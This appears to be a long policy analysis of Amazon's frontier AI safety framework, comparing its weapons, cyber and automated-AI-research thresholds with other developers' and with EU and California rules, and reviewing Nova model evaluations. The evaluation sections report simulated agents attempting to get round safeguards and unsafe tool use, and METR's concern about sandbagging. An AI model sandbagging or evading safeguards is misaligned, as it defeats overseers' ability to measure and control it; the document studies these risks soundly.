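How high Amazon's weapons threshold is depends on what "non-subject matter expert" means, which Amazon does not specify. The phrase could cover a biology undergraduate, who is not yet an expert, as Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's High level do. It could also mean a member of the public with no training, which would put Amazon's threshold near OpenAI's Critical level. A model would reach the threshold earlier on the first reading, because a student needs less help than a layperson.

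Amazon's only threshold for AI research is equivalent to Google DeepMind's second, which is full automation. Amazon has no equivalent of Google DeepMind's first threshold, where AI substantially speeds up progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. It also has no equivalent of OpenAI's High level, a model that can do open-ended machine learning tasks on a production codebase.

Anthropic's threshold comes earlier as well. A model reaches it by doing the job of a junior remote researcher or by causing an extreme speed-up in the growth of effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic estimated that it had grown roughly 35-fold a year since 2018. The speed-up condition is two years of such growth in one year, or about a thousandfold. A model could meet either condition while people still did much of the work.

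The thresholds a company chooses affect its security measures. Google DeepMind matched each of its thresholds to a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where the levels reflect how capable a thief a company's defences should stop. It recommended level 2 for its weapons and cyber thresholds, level 3 for a model that doubles the pace of AI research and level 4 for one that automates it. Amazon promises one general set of Security Measures for a model that crosses any threshold, and has no measure tied to a model that speeds up AI research without automating it.

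### The cyber threshold, clause by clause

Nearly every part of Amazon's single-sentence cyber threshold has a forerunner, but no earlier document contains all the parts.

OpenAI called its category "cybersecurity", Google DeepMind used "cyber", and Anthropic used "cyber operations". The executive order used "offensive cyber operations", the full phrase that became Amazon's title. Microsoft, whose framework also appears in METR's March 2025 comparison, called its domain "offensive cyberoperations". The phrase is common in US national security writing, so Amazon and Microsoft could each have taken it from there, from the order or from Forum discussions. Amazon uses the phrase inconsistently, writing "Offensive Cybersecurity" in its passage on AI research, which may mean that different people or sources contributed to the draft.

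The threshold then requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". This comparison with public tools is plausibly Amazon's own idea, because Amazon used a similar one in its 2023 statement to the UK government, before OpenAI published a framework. Amazon's baseline has no date, so it shifts as public tools improve, whereas Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023.

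Four months after Amazon published its framework, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described a drawback of each baseline in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A company with a fixed baseline may have to hold back a model while less careful rivals release theirs. With a shifting baseline, many models can each add a small amount of risk without crossing a threshold, until the total is large. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice between baselines as an open question.

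Amazon's next condition is that the user is "a moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't specify such a user in their cyber wording, but Magic refers to an undergraduate and Microsoft to a "low-to-medium skilled actor". Anthropic and OpenAI do use undergraduates as a benchmark in their weapons thresholds. Amazon may have adapted the idea from those thresholds or taken it from Magic.

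That user must be able to "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities". OpenAI had earlier written of "high-value exploits", meaning scarce, easy-to-use attacks on well-defended systems, such as one that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. Amazon does not define "high-value". OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out of its lowest risk level because, in its view, the harm comes mostly from building an exploit and using it against a target. Amazon's threshold is consistent with that argument, since discovery alone doesn't meet it, but Amazon gives no reason for this.

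Finally, the model must let the user "automate the development and exploitation of such vulnerabilities". The executive order paired automated discovery with automated exploitation, whereas in Amazon's version a person discovers the flaw with the model's help and automation covers what comes after. Attackers develop exploits, not vulnerabilities, so the clause reads like a merger of "developing exploits", an idea in OpenAI's text, and "exploiting vulnerabilities", an idea in the order. This is a small clue that Amazon drew on both, but hurried editing would explain the wording equally well.

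Amazon included none of the numbers that other companies had published. Google DeepMind's threshold for assisted attacks requires costs to fall by a factor of ten or more. Magic uses the same factor for an expert attacker looking for unknown flaws, and allows the undergraduate it describes three months and $1 million of computing. If Amazon worked from either text, it removed every number. Without numbers, its threshold is harder to test against but easier to keep unchanged as prices fall.

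### AI research as a multiplier of other risks

Amazon includes automated AI research because it could hasten the arrival of models that pose greater weapons, cyber or other severe risks. Others had made this argument earlier. Google DeepMind wrote that this ability may "exacerbate frontier AI risks", including those in its other domains, and Magic wrote something similar.

The closest parallel is in a national security memorandum on AI, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024 to fulfil a directive in Executive Order 14110. It lists abilities for the US AI Safety Institute to test for. One of these, as METR quotes it, is automating the "development and deployment of other models" that have cyber, biological or chemical weapon, or autonomous malicious capabilities.

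Amazon's threshold requires a system that fully automates "the research, development, and deployment of frontier models that will pose severe risk". Like the memorandum, it includes deployment and covers only work on dangerous models. The research thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft have neither feature; they stop at research or at the "AI R&D pipeline". The restriction to dangerous models makes more sense in the memorandum, where the government had already listed the dangerous abilities and wanted to know whether a model could pass them on to other models.

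Amazon also had an obvious way to learn of the memorandum, because the AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Amazon names among the bodies through which it shares findings. The memorandum lists the same abilities as Amazon, plus malicious behaviour that a model carries out by itself. This resemblance is the hardest to attribute to chance of all those between Amazon's text and earlier ones, although Amazon never mentions the memorandum.

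The multiplier argument also raises the question of whether AI research should be a separate domain. If it matters only because it brings forward weapons and cyber abilities, a company could account for it when testing those abilities, as Meta did. According to METR, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and treats automated AI research as an "enabling" ability that might improve a model beyond its current test results. A separate domain is easier to justify with the arguments of OpenAI and Anthropic, who feared that research would outpace human control or evaluation. Amazon's February text makes AI research a separate domain but relies on the multiplier argument, which fits Meta's approach.

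### Persuasion and autonomy

Of OpenAI's four categories, Amazon's framework leaves out persuasion and most of model autonomy. OpenAI tracked persuasion because a model could make skilled persuasion almost free to produce. At its High level, a model's content would be as effective as a person who can change opinion across a whole country, which could affect elections. At Critical, the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Both levels compare the model with human writers and speakers, so a company could test for them with the controlled trials that Amazon already planned to use for uplift.

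Amazon did not explain why it left persuasion out. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a persuasion domain in February 2025, so Amazon's choice matched that of two of the three leading developers.

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the critical level of autonomy if it can survive and copy itself in the wild at a profit, or steal its own weights. One of OpenAI's examples of the medium level is a model that can start a server on AWS. Amazon's framework does not discuss self-copying models, although the company would have had a particular reason to consider them because it rents out the kind of computer they would need.

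Other developers were giving autonomy less emphasis, but they still addressed it. Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that its new section on misaligned systems covered most of the advanced risk, and that autonomy, as a form of misuse, did not need heightened deployment safeguards. Amazon had the same misuse list as Google DeepMind but no section on misalignment to cover the remaining risk.

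In April 2025, two months after Amazon published its framework, OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which cut its tracked categories from four to three. METR lists them as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. This list was much closer to Amazon's than the 2023 version had been.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, including through its rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Long-range autonomy, self-replication, and nuclear and radiological risks became research categories, which OpenAI studies because they could pose severe risks but which do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Because nuclear and radiological risks are now research categories, OpenAI's weapons domain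 is narrower than Amazon's.

OpenAI probably did not take this list from Amazon, because it had covered all three areas since 2023 and only had to drop or move its other areas. The revision is better evidence that companies with different starting points were settling on similar lists. But not all the lists stayed similar. By December 2025, METR listed harmful manipulation and misalignment among Google DeepMind's domains, and both remain in the contents of Google DeepMind's later version 3.1.

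### Three grades of debt

Amazon acknowledges METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments. These acknowledgements explain why the document exists and where some of its testing vocabulary came from, but not where the three risk areas came from. METR's feedback could have affected the choice of domains, because METR already knew which thresholds three other companies shared, but neither Amazon nor METR has said what the feedback covered. Unlike Google DeepMind, Amazon credits no other developer.

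The strongest evidence in the wording that Amazon drew on earlier texts is the passage on automating the development and deployment of dangerous models, which follows the 2024 memorandum in two unusual details. The term "Critical Capability Threshold" and the undergraduate attacker, both of which Magic also used, are the next strongest. "High-value", a phrase shared with OpenAI, is weaker evidence because people who trade in software flaws talk about their value anyway. Each of these matches could be a coincidence, but four or five in a document with only three thresholds make it probable that Amazon's drafters consulted some earlier texts.

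Microsoft's framework came out at about the same time as Amazon's. METR's comparison lists Microsoft's risk areas as CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy, including AI research. The two frameworks agree on the first two titles and on a moderately skilled user, though neither company had much time to copy the other's published text. Both companies belonged to the Forum and had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so shared conversations or shared government sources are a better explanation than imitation. They also better explain why both frameworks group four kinds of weapon under "CBRN", use the idea of uplift, and cover weapons and cyber operations at all.

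The Forum's June 2025 report supports this reading, though it was published after Amazon's framework and so can't be a source for it. The report describes an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third is broader than Amazon's third area because it includes systems that act against human intentions as well as those that automate AI research.

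The Frontier Model Forum also lists four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier safety framework: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. Amazon's own rule, that a risk should be severe, be unique to frontier models and need special tests, overlaps with the first two but has no counterpart to the others. Amazon was a member of the Forum while it was working out this position, so each may have influenced the other.

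### The case that Amazon judged for itself

Amazon had other lists to choose from, which is the best argument that it used independent judgement. METR's table of the twelve policies in March 2025 includes AI research in six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta had joined the Forum in the same month as Amazon and signed the same commitments, but it did not make AI research a separate domain. Naver, the South Korean internet company, had a loss-of-control category instead, and xAI divided its risks into malicious use and loss of control. If commitments and meetings had dictated the list, these companies should have agreed more closely.

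Amazon's single threshold per domain can also be seen as a choice. Amazon could have copied OpenAI, which had four grades in each category, or Google DeepMind, which had two in some. A single threshold is simpler to apply and makes clear that a model over it needs safeguards before release. But the structure was not new, since Anthropic had one threshold per domain in October 2024 and Magic appears to have done the same. In AI research, Amazon's single threshold is the one the other companies reached last.

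Some of the details seem to be Amazon's own. Its weapons threshold is the only one in METR's comparison that requires the model's instruction to be "interactive", which distinguishes a chatbot from a textbook. Its cyber threshold combines a skilled but limited human user with automation of the later steps, while OpenAI mostly described a model working alone. Amazon was also the only one of these companies to begin its AI research threshold by describing a benefit.

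Amazon's omissions are the hardest to interpret. It may have left out persuasion because it judged the science too weak, and loss of control because it decided to stay with harms that uplift tests can measure. Both omissions are equally consistent with Amazon having little time and keeping only the risks that most of its peers covered. Amazon published no argument for its choices, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Its independence therefore shows mostly in how it combined and phrased its thresholds, and much less in its choice of risks.

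### Evidence that would separate copying from convergence

Dated drafts would be the most helpful evidence of where Amazon's three domains came from. If a draft listed all three before Google DeepMind's second version or the October 2024 memorandum appeared, the later text could not have been the source. Drafts showing that Amazon cut persuasion or autonomy from a longer list would suggest that it chose the domains deliberately, especially if they gave reasons. METR's comments would show whether an outside adviser had proposed a domain or a phrase. The Forum's records of what members said to one another would also help.

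Some of that exchange was deliberately private. Anthropic treated its more detailed list of the CBRN abilities that concerned it as sensitive, but planned to share the list with the Forum and with government AI safety institutes. Amazon could have drawn on such material without being free to cite it. If so, the lack of footnotes in its public text would mislead readers about how much work lay behind the text.

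The clearest sign of independent work would be Amazon's own threat models, which are studies of who might misuse a model, what steps they would take and where they would get stuck. These would have to explain choices that the framework does not, such as why it assumes the weapons user is a non-expert but the hacker has some training.

Other developers also gave little explanation of their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, later reviewed several developers' frameworks, though not Amazon's. It found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind had referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. A company that borrowed their thresholds in early 2025 would therefore have found little published reasoning behind them.

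## Testing the Nova models against the list, July 2025 to January 2026

Amazon staff have published two reports on testing models against the three thresholds. In July 2025 Krishna and colleagues reported on Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model. On 27 January 2026 Krishna and a largely overlapping team reported on Nova 2.0 Lite. Each team concluded that its model was below all three thresholds and safe to release.

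Neither Nova Premier nor Nova 2 Lite led the field. Nova Premier came out on 30 April 2025, according to *Nova Premier*, a page on the AI comparison site Artificial Analysis. *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that by the end of that year it scored 32 on the site's index of general ability, against 73 for Google's leading model. When Amazon launched the Nova 2 family, it described Lite as a model for "everyday workloads", compared it with other companies' smaller models, and called Nova 2 Pro its most intelligent model. The January evaluation covers only Lite, with reports promised on other Nova models as they became generally available.

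### Scores on borrowed tests

Amazon's evaluators started with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The table shows the results for weapons and cyber operations. Both teams used Nova Pro, an earlier Amazon model, for comparison.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Recall of hazardous biology (1,273 multiple-choice questions) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
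| WMDP-Chem | Recall of hazardous chemistry (408 multiple-choice questions) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting an error in a laboratory procedure (108 questions) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in 11 biology protocols (800 open-ended items) | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology procedures | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | Solving 40 hacking challenges alone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
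| Cybench, guided | Solving the same challenges in smaller steps | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Premier did only slightly better than Pro at recalling facts, but about twice as well on two of the three tests of laboratory procedure. Procedure matters more than recall for Amazon's weapons threshold.

Krishna and colleagues reassured readers about Premier's recall scores by noting that leading models typically score between 40 and 90 per cent on such tests. Premier's scores were not unusual, but the comparison doesn't measure how dangerous a typical model is. WMDP is also only a proxy, because its makers removed sensitive material before publishing it. A high score therefore indicates knowledge close to the dangerous kind.

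Amazon built almost none of these tests. A consortium of more than twenty universities, consultancies and companies made WMDP, the research organisation FutureHouse made ProtocolQA, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test. Other developers use these tests too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had used versions of ProtocolQA and the virology test, and Google DeepMind had also used WMDP.

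Amazon therefore relied on other organisations for its measurements as well as for parts of its list. Shared tests make companies' models easier to compare, but they also draw attention to the risks that already have tests. Amazon's weapons domain covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but every weapons benchmark in the table covers biology or chemistry, and none focuses on the other two. Amazon's partners later ran a trial with people and reported material uplift only in the radiological domain.

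For Lite, the evaluators added their own test, for which experts collected structural images of 105 chemicals and wrote questions about them. The test measured whether the model answered safe questions accurately and refused dangerous ones. Lite's accuracy fell between Pro's and Premier's, and Lite handled the dangerous questions more safely than Premier.

### From a virology score to a verdict

Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent. Amazon's threshold refers to expert-level instruction, so a model that outscores experts appears to meet at least that part of it, but the score alone does not establish that the model crosses the threshold.

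Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, because a model that does worse than specialists is less likely to substitute for one. Lite scored above that threshold, so Amazon could not use the test to rule out risk.

The comparison with experts may also be misleading. SecureBio recommends a version of the test in which a model must pick out every correct answer to a question. An easier version requires only one. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 scored 59 per cent on the easier version and 44 per cent on the harder one. The human average comes from the harder version. Krishna and colleagues don't specify which version they gave Lite. If they used the easier one, Lite's 29 per cent does not show that it beat the experts.

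Even if Lite did beat them, the score would not show that it met the threshold. The test covers virology, and a model that troubleshoots a laboratory procedure well may still fail to help a beginner carry one out. The threshold also requires material uplift over public tools, and enough help for a beginner to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The test includes no beginners or comparison group, and it does not cover the later stages of that process.

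The evaluators compared Lite's score with those of Premier and Pro but set no score that would have counted against the model. This is common in the industry. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Amazon's benchmark could raise concern but could not establish whether Lite was below the threshold. The verdict that it was rested on a separate study with people.

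### Testing for weapons uplift with people

Amazon hired a firm called Nemesys Insights to test Premier. The firm asked the model 120 questions about biology and had three experts score each answer. Premier refused 17 per cent of the questions, partly deflected another 18 per cent and answered the remaining 78 questions directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions the model should definitely not answer. They rated its direct answers at 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

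Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. The review did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also had no comparison group working without the model, so it could not measure uplift. Krishna and colleagues, however, say their evaluation combined benchmarks and red-teaming with uplift studies. They describe no new safeguard in response to the 44 answers, but they promise more rigorous testing of later models.

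The study for Lite was much larger. According to Krishna and colleagues, Nemesys ran an exercise with nearly 800 participants and judged the model below the overall weapons threshold, but found meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

Six months later, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and Nemesys described such a study in detail in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They call the model only "a pre-release frontier model". It was probably Lite, because the partner and the radiological finding are the same, but their study had 527 participants, which leaves the link uncertain.

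The participants were non-experts who planned an imaginary attack, and the researchers divided them into three groups:

- One group planned with an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.
- One group used only the search engine.
- One group used the model from the start.

This design separates two kinds of uplift. Comparing people who started with the model against people who started with search shows how much the model helps someone write a plan from nothing. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision shows how much it helps improve an existing plan. Sixty-seven specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

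Gupta and colleagues set their criteria for material uplift in advance. A score had to rise by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of the scale, in both comparisons. At least 10 per cent of a sample of the model's instruction also had to reach expert level, and more than 70 per cent of the plans made with the model had to involve interactive technical instruction. Finally, the experts' estimates of a plan's chances of success had to exceed the success rate of comparable historical plots.

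The model met the conditions on instruction in all four domains. The share rated at expert level ranged from 19 per cent in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. Only the radiological domain also met the conditions on material uplift and chances of success, so it was the only one to meet every condition.

The condition on chances of success was easier to meet in some domains than in others because its thresholds depend on past plots. The threshold for delivering a weapon was 55 per cent for chemical weapons, 26 per cent for biological ones and 7 per cent for radiological ones. The experts' average estimate for radiological plans was 23 per cent, above the radiological threshold but below the other two. The finding of material uplift does not depend on these thresholds.

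### What the weapons study settled

Amazon's threshold refers to a model that enables someone to produce and deploy "a CBRN weapon", which ordinarily means any one of the four types. If the study of 527 people did test Lite, the model met every condition that Amazon's researchers had set for one of the four. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless placed it below the "overall" threshold, but Amazon's framework does not describe an overall result that combines the four types. Gupta and colleagues likewise summarise their results as below the threshold overall, with radiological uplift slightly above it.

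Amazon strengthened the safeguards in either case. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, and that the model no longer exceeded the criteria when retested. The classification still matters because crossing a threshold triggers the framework's review by senior leaders. Neither team reports whether Amazon held that review.

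Gupta and colleagues also filled in details that Amazon had left open in February 2025. They defined a non-expert as someone with a little relevant training, such as one college course, but no finished degree. They set no minimum training for nuclear weapons, but in the other three domains they excluded people with no training because such people could not act on a model's advice. This definition places Amazon's threshold near Anthropic's. Participants in the comparison group had an ordinary search engine but no other company's AI model.

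The study is the clearest sign of Amazon's independent work on any of the three domains. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI had both run controlled trials of this kind in 2024, RAND with 15 teams and OpenAI with 100 people, but only for biology. Amazon's trial was larger than the earlier ones that Gupta and colleagues list, and it gave a separate result for each type of weapon. They also argue that Amazon's requirement that a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon has no equivalent for CBRN in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

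As in every study of this type, nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work. Participants also had only one or two days, while a real attacker could take months.

### Cyber operations

Amazon tested Premier and Lite on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. Premier solved no more of them than Nova Pro had. Lite solved four without guidance and six with it, and most of its improvement came on the easiest problems. Lite did far better on multiple-choice tests of security knowledge such as CyberMetric, where it scored above 85 per cent.

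These challenges could show that a model was below Amazon's threshold but not that it had crossed it. Each has a planted flaw and a known answer, whereas the threshold concerns new, high-value vulnerabilities. A model that struggles with easy exercises is unlikely to help anyone find flaws that professionals have missed. If a model solved all 40, Amazon would need a harder test to find out whether it could help find such flaws.

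Amazon also had people test both models. Its security teams examined Premier and concluded that the model's guardrails were good enough to meet the requirement. For Lite, testers used practice networks from the training company Hack The Box. They found only a marginal improvement, within 10 per cent of a human baseline, and only in cloud security. They tried the model both alone and as an assistant to a person, which suits a threshold about helping a moderately skilled attacker. But Krishna and colleagues don't say how many testers there were or how skilled they were, so readers can't tell whether the baseline represents the attacker in Amazon's threshold. They name no outside reviewer for this domain in either evaluation.

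Amazon's framework separates the question of what a model can do from whether its safeguards work, but the report on Premier also mixes the two. In one Cybench challenge, content filters stopped Premier before it finished. Krishna and colleagues suggest that other failures came more from the model's training to be cautious than from a lack of knowledge. If so, the unchanged score understates what Premier could do without its safeguards.

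That matters more when a company releases a model's weights, as Amazon (2026) did with Ergo in December 2026, because anyone can then run and modify the model without the company's filters. It would matter little if customers could use the model only through Amazon's service and its filters never failed.

### Automated AI research

For the third domain, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks built by METR. A model works alone on problems such as repairing a damaged language model or speeding up a training run. The benchmark compares AI systems with human experts, but in both evaluations Amazon described three tasks in words and did not report a total score or a human comparison.

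Premier could plan and debug, but it did not complete whole research workflows. In the repair task, it worked out much of the damaged model's structure but then submitted a version that crashed. In the same task, Lite tried to copy weights between models of different sizes and failed. It found a valid way to speed up the training run by trial and error. In a task to design a language model from a restricted set of parts, Lite kept changing the design and overlooked the need to train it.

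METR reviewed Premier's results on six tasks and found every solution either broken or clearly worse than the reference answer. It concluded that Premier had not crossed Amazon's threshold, and reached the same conclusion about Lite from transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. METR's judgement adds expertise from outside the company, but Amazon depended on the same organisation to comment on its framework, build the main test and review the results.

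RE-Bench has the same limitation as the hacking challenges. Failing its short engineering tasks is good evidence that a model can't replace a whole research staff, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can, because Amazon's threshold also includes choosing what to research, training a frontier model and deploying it. If a model scored well, its developer would need other evidence, and Amazon has not described what it would use.

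Amazon added a test of its own for Premier, in which copies of the model worked together or competed in simulated projects. Other AI models judged their conduct, including unsafe use of tools and attempts to get round safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2 per cent of Premier's agents for review and found at least one problem in 56 per cent of its scenarios. The figures for Nova Pro were 17.4 and 33 per cent. Krishna and colleagues report that none of this behaviour crossed a critical threshold. But Amazon's threshold concerns the ability to replace researchers, so bad conduct in the simulations could not have crossed it. The test is closer to the loss-of-control risks that Amazon left off its list.

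METR looked for early signs of sabotage and deception in these scenarios and saw none. It noted that Amazon's filters had been running and recommended repeating some tests with safeguards off to rule out "sandbagging", meaning that a model performs below its real ability. This is the most specific outside criticism in either paper. The later evaluation addresses part of it, since METR wrote that Amazon had supplied information that helped it rule out severe under-elicitation, a failure by testers to draw out what a model can do. Neither METR nor Amazon says whether the new tests ran without filters. Krishna and colleagues mention multi-agent stress tests in their introduction but give no results for Lite.

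### How much effort went into each domain

By January 2026, Amazon had put by far the most work into testing for weapons risks. That work involved hundreds of participants and an outside firm, and dozens of experts scored plans in the study that Gupta and colleagues describe. Amazon tested for cyber operations risks with public benchmarks and manual testing, but named no outside reviewer. For automated AI research, it used a public benchmark and ran a short series of simulations on one model, and METR reviewed the results.

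Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. A controlled trial suits the weapons threshold but not the one for AI research, which involves no human user. Researchers could also run such a trial for cyber operations, with moderately skilled attackers in place of non-experts, but Amazon reported none for either model. Earlier work probably contributed too, since RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published studies of biological uplift that Amazon could build on.

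### Reasons for the list

Neither evaluation includes an argument for the choice of domains. Krishna and colleagues state that these are the three areas that pose high public safety risks and cite Amazon's framework. Each chapter opens with a sentence or two on why its subject is dangerous, for example that language models can lower the barrier to misusing sensitive knowledge or turn complex hacking knowledge into plain instructions. These sentences explain why the evaluators tested each area, but they don't compare it with other candidates, such as persuasion or loss of control, and they cite no study of how an attack would unfold.

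The wording of the third domain also changes between documents. Amazon's framework titles it "Automated AI R&D", and the threshold restricts it to dangerous models. In the Nova Premier evaluation, Krishna and colleagues list it as "Automated AI R&D for severe risks such as CBRN and offensive security". Under that wording, AI research matters mainly as a route to the first two dangers. Yet they open their chapter on it with a broader concern about self-improving AI and covert sabotage. The RE-Bench tasks don't fit the narrower title either, since they involve ordinary machine learning unrelated to weapons or hacking. In the Lite evaluation, Krishna and colleagues returned to the shorter title without explaining the change.

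## Legal requirements and outside reviews of the list, 2025 to 2026

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. No later version has been found, nor has a separate Amazon document written for the European Union or California. Amazon's October 2025 report under the G7 scheme, which the OECD publishes, links to the original file. In December 2025 METR listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, but listed Amazon's without a version number. Gupta and colleagues still used the original weapons threshold in July 2026.

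Amazon may still have kept its promise, since a review could end with no change. The unchanged text is harder to reconcile with Amazon's other promise, to update the framework after significant technological developments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes one such development. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns this kind of ability and compares a model with publicly available tools. Once such systems become public, the same Amazon model could count as less dangerous, because the framework still doesn't exclude other companies' models from the comparison.

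The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they revised their policies. Amazon's narrower promise, which covers only deployment, has not changed.

### Two lists written by others

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. A developer can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission lists Amazon as a signatory to all three chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

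For each model that poses systemic risk, the safety and security chapter requires a signatory to assess four risks (CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and to look for others. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

California's list is part of Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed the year before and relies on transparency to hold developers to account. Large developers must publish a framework and update it every year (ZwillGen, a law firm, 2025).

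The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, and the table shows them alongside the other two lists.

| Risk | Amazon's framework | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
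|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Enabling a non-expert to produce and deploy one | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by making them more harmful | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling a moderately skilled person to find and exploit new flaws | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Automated AI research | Separate domain | One possible source of loss of control | Not listed |
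| Loss of control | Not listed | Listed | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Other serious crimes by a model acting alone | Not listed | Not listed | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |

All three lists include weapons, but California's definition does not require the person receiving help to be a non-expert, so a model that helped a trained chemist make a weapon could fall under the statute while staying below Amazon's threshold. For cyberattacks, Amazon and the EU focus on models that help attackers, whereas California counts only attacks that a model carries out largely by itself.

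Loss of control is the clearest gap in Amazon's list because both lawmakers include it. Amazon's third domain overlaps with the EU's version of this risk, which covers AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own. But Amazon's threshold doesn't measure whether a model obeys the people running it.

Amazon does address control in its wider programme. *Responsible AI*, a page on its corporate website, lists "controllability" among eight priorities and defines it as having mechanisms to monitor and steer an AI system's behaviour. The other seven are fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Manipulation is not on the list, and none of the eight priorities comes with a level of ability at which Amazon would hold a model back.

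Both lists came out after February 2025, so Amazon could not have copied either one then. But it had seen an earlier version of the point about control in the 2023 executive order. Both new lists would have been available for a review in early 2026.

### What the rules ask of a threshold

The Code and the statute also set conditions on the thresholds. As METR quotes the Code, a signatory must define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be based on model capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Amazon's thresholds are based on capabilities, but it is doubtful that they are measurable, because Amazon sets no score for any of them. Amazon also has only one tier per domain, so if a model crossed it, Amazon would have to write a higher one to meet the Code. The radiological result from Amazon's trial with non-experts shows that this could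 happen soon.

California requires less, in that a developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds but can choose whether to use several tiers. Amazon's framework would probably meet this requirement. It would do worse on internal use, which the statute requires a framework to cover, because Amazon's commitments focus on public release and mostly leave internal use out.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the statute allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers some reason to make fewer and more general commitments.

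### Whether Amazon's models fall under the rules

Signing the Code does not by itself mean that the safety chapter applies to any of Amazon's models. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which Amazon far exceeds. Whether either set of rules covers Amazon's models therefore depends on how much computing Amazon used to train them, and its framework gives no figure.

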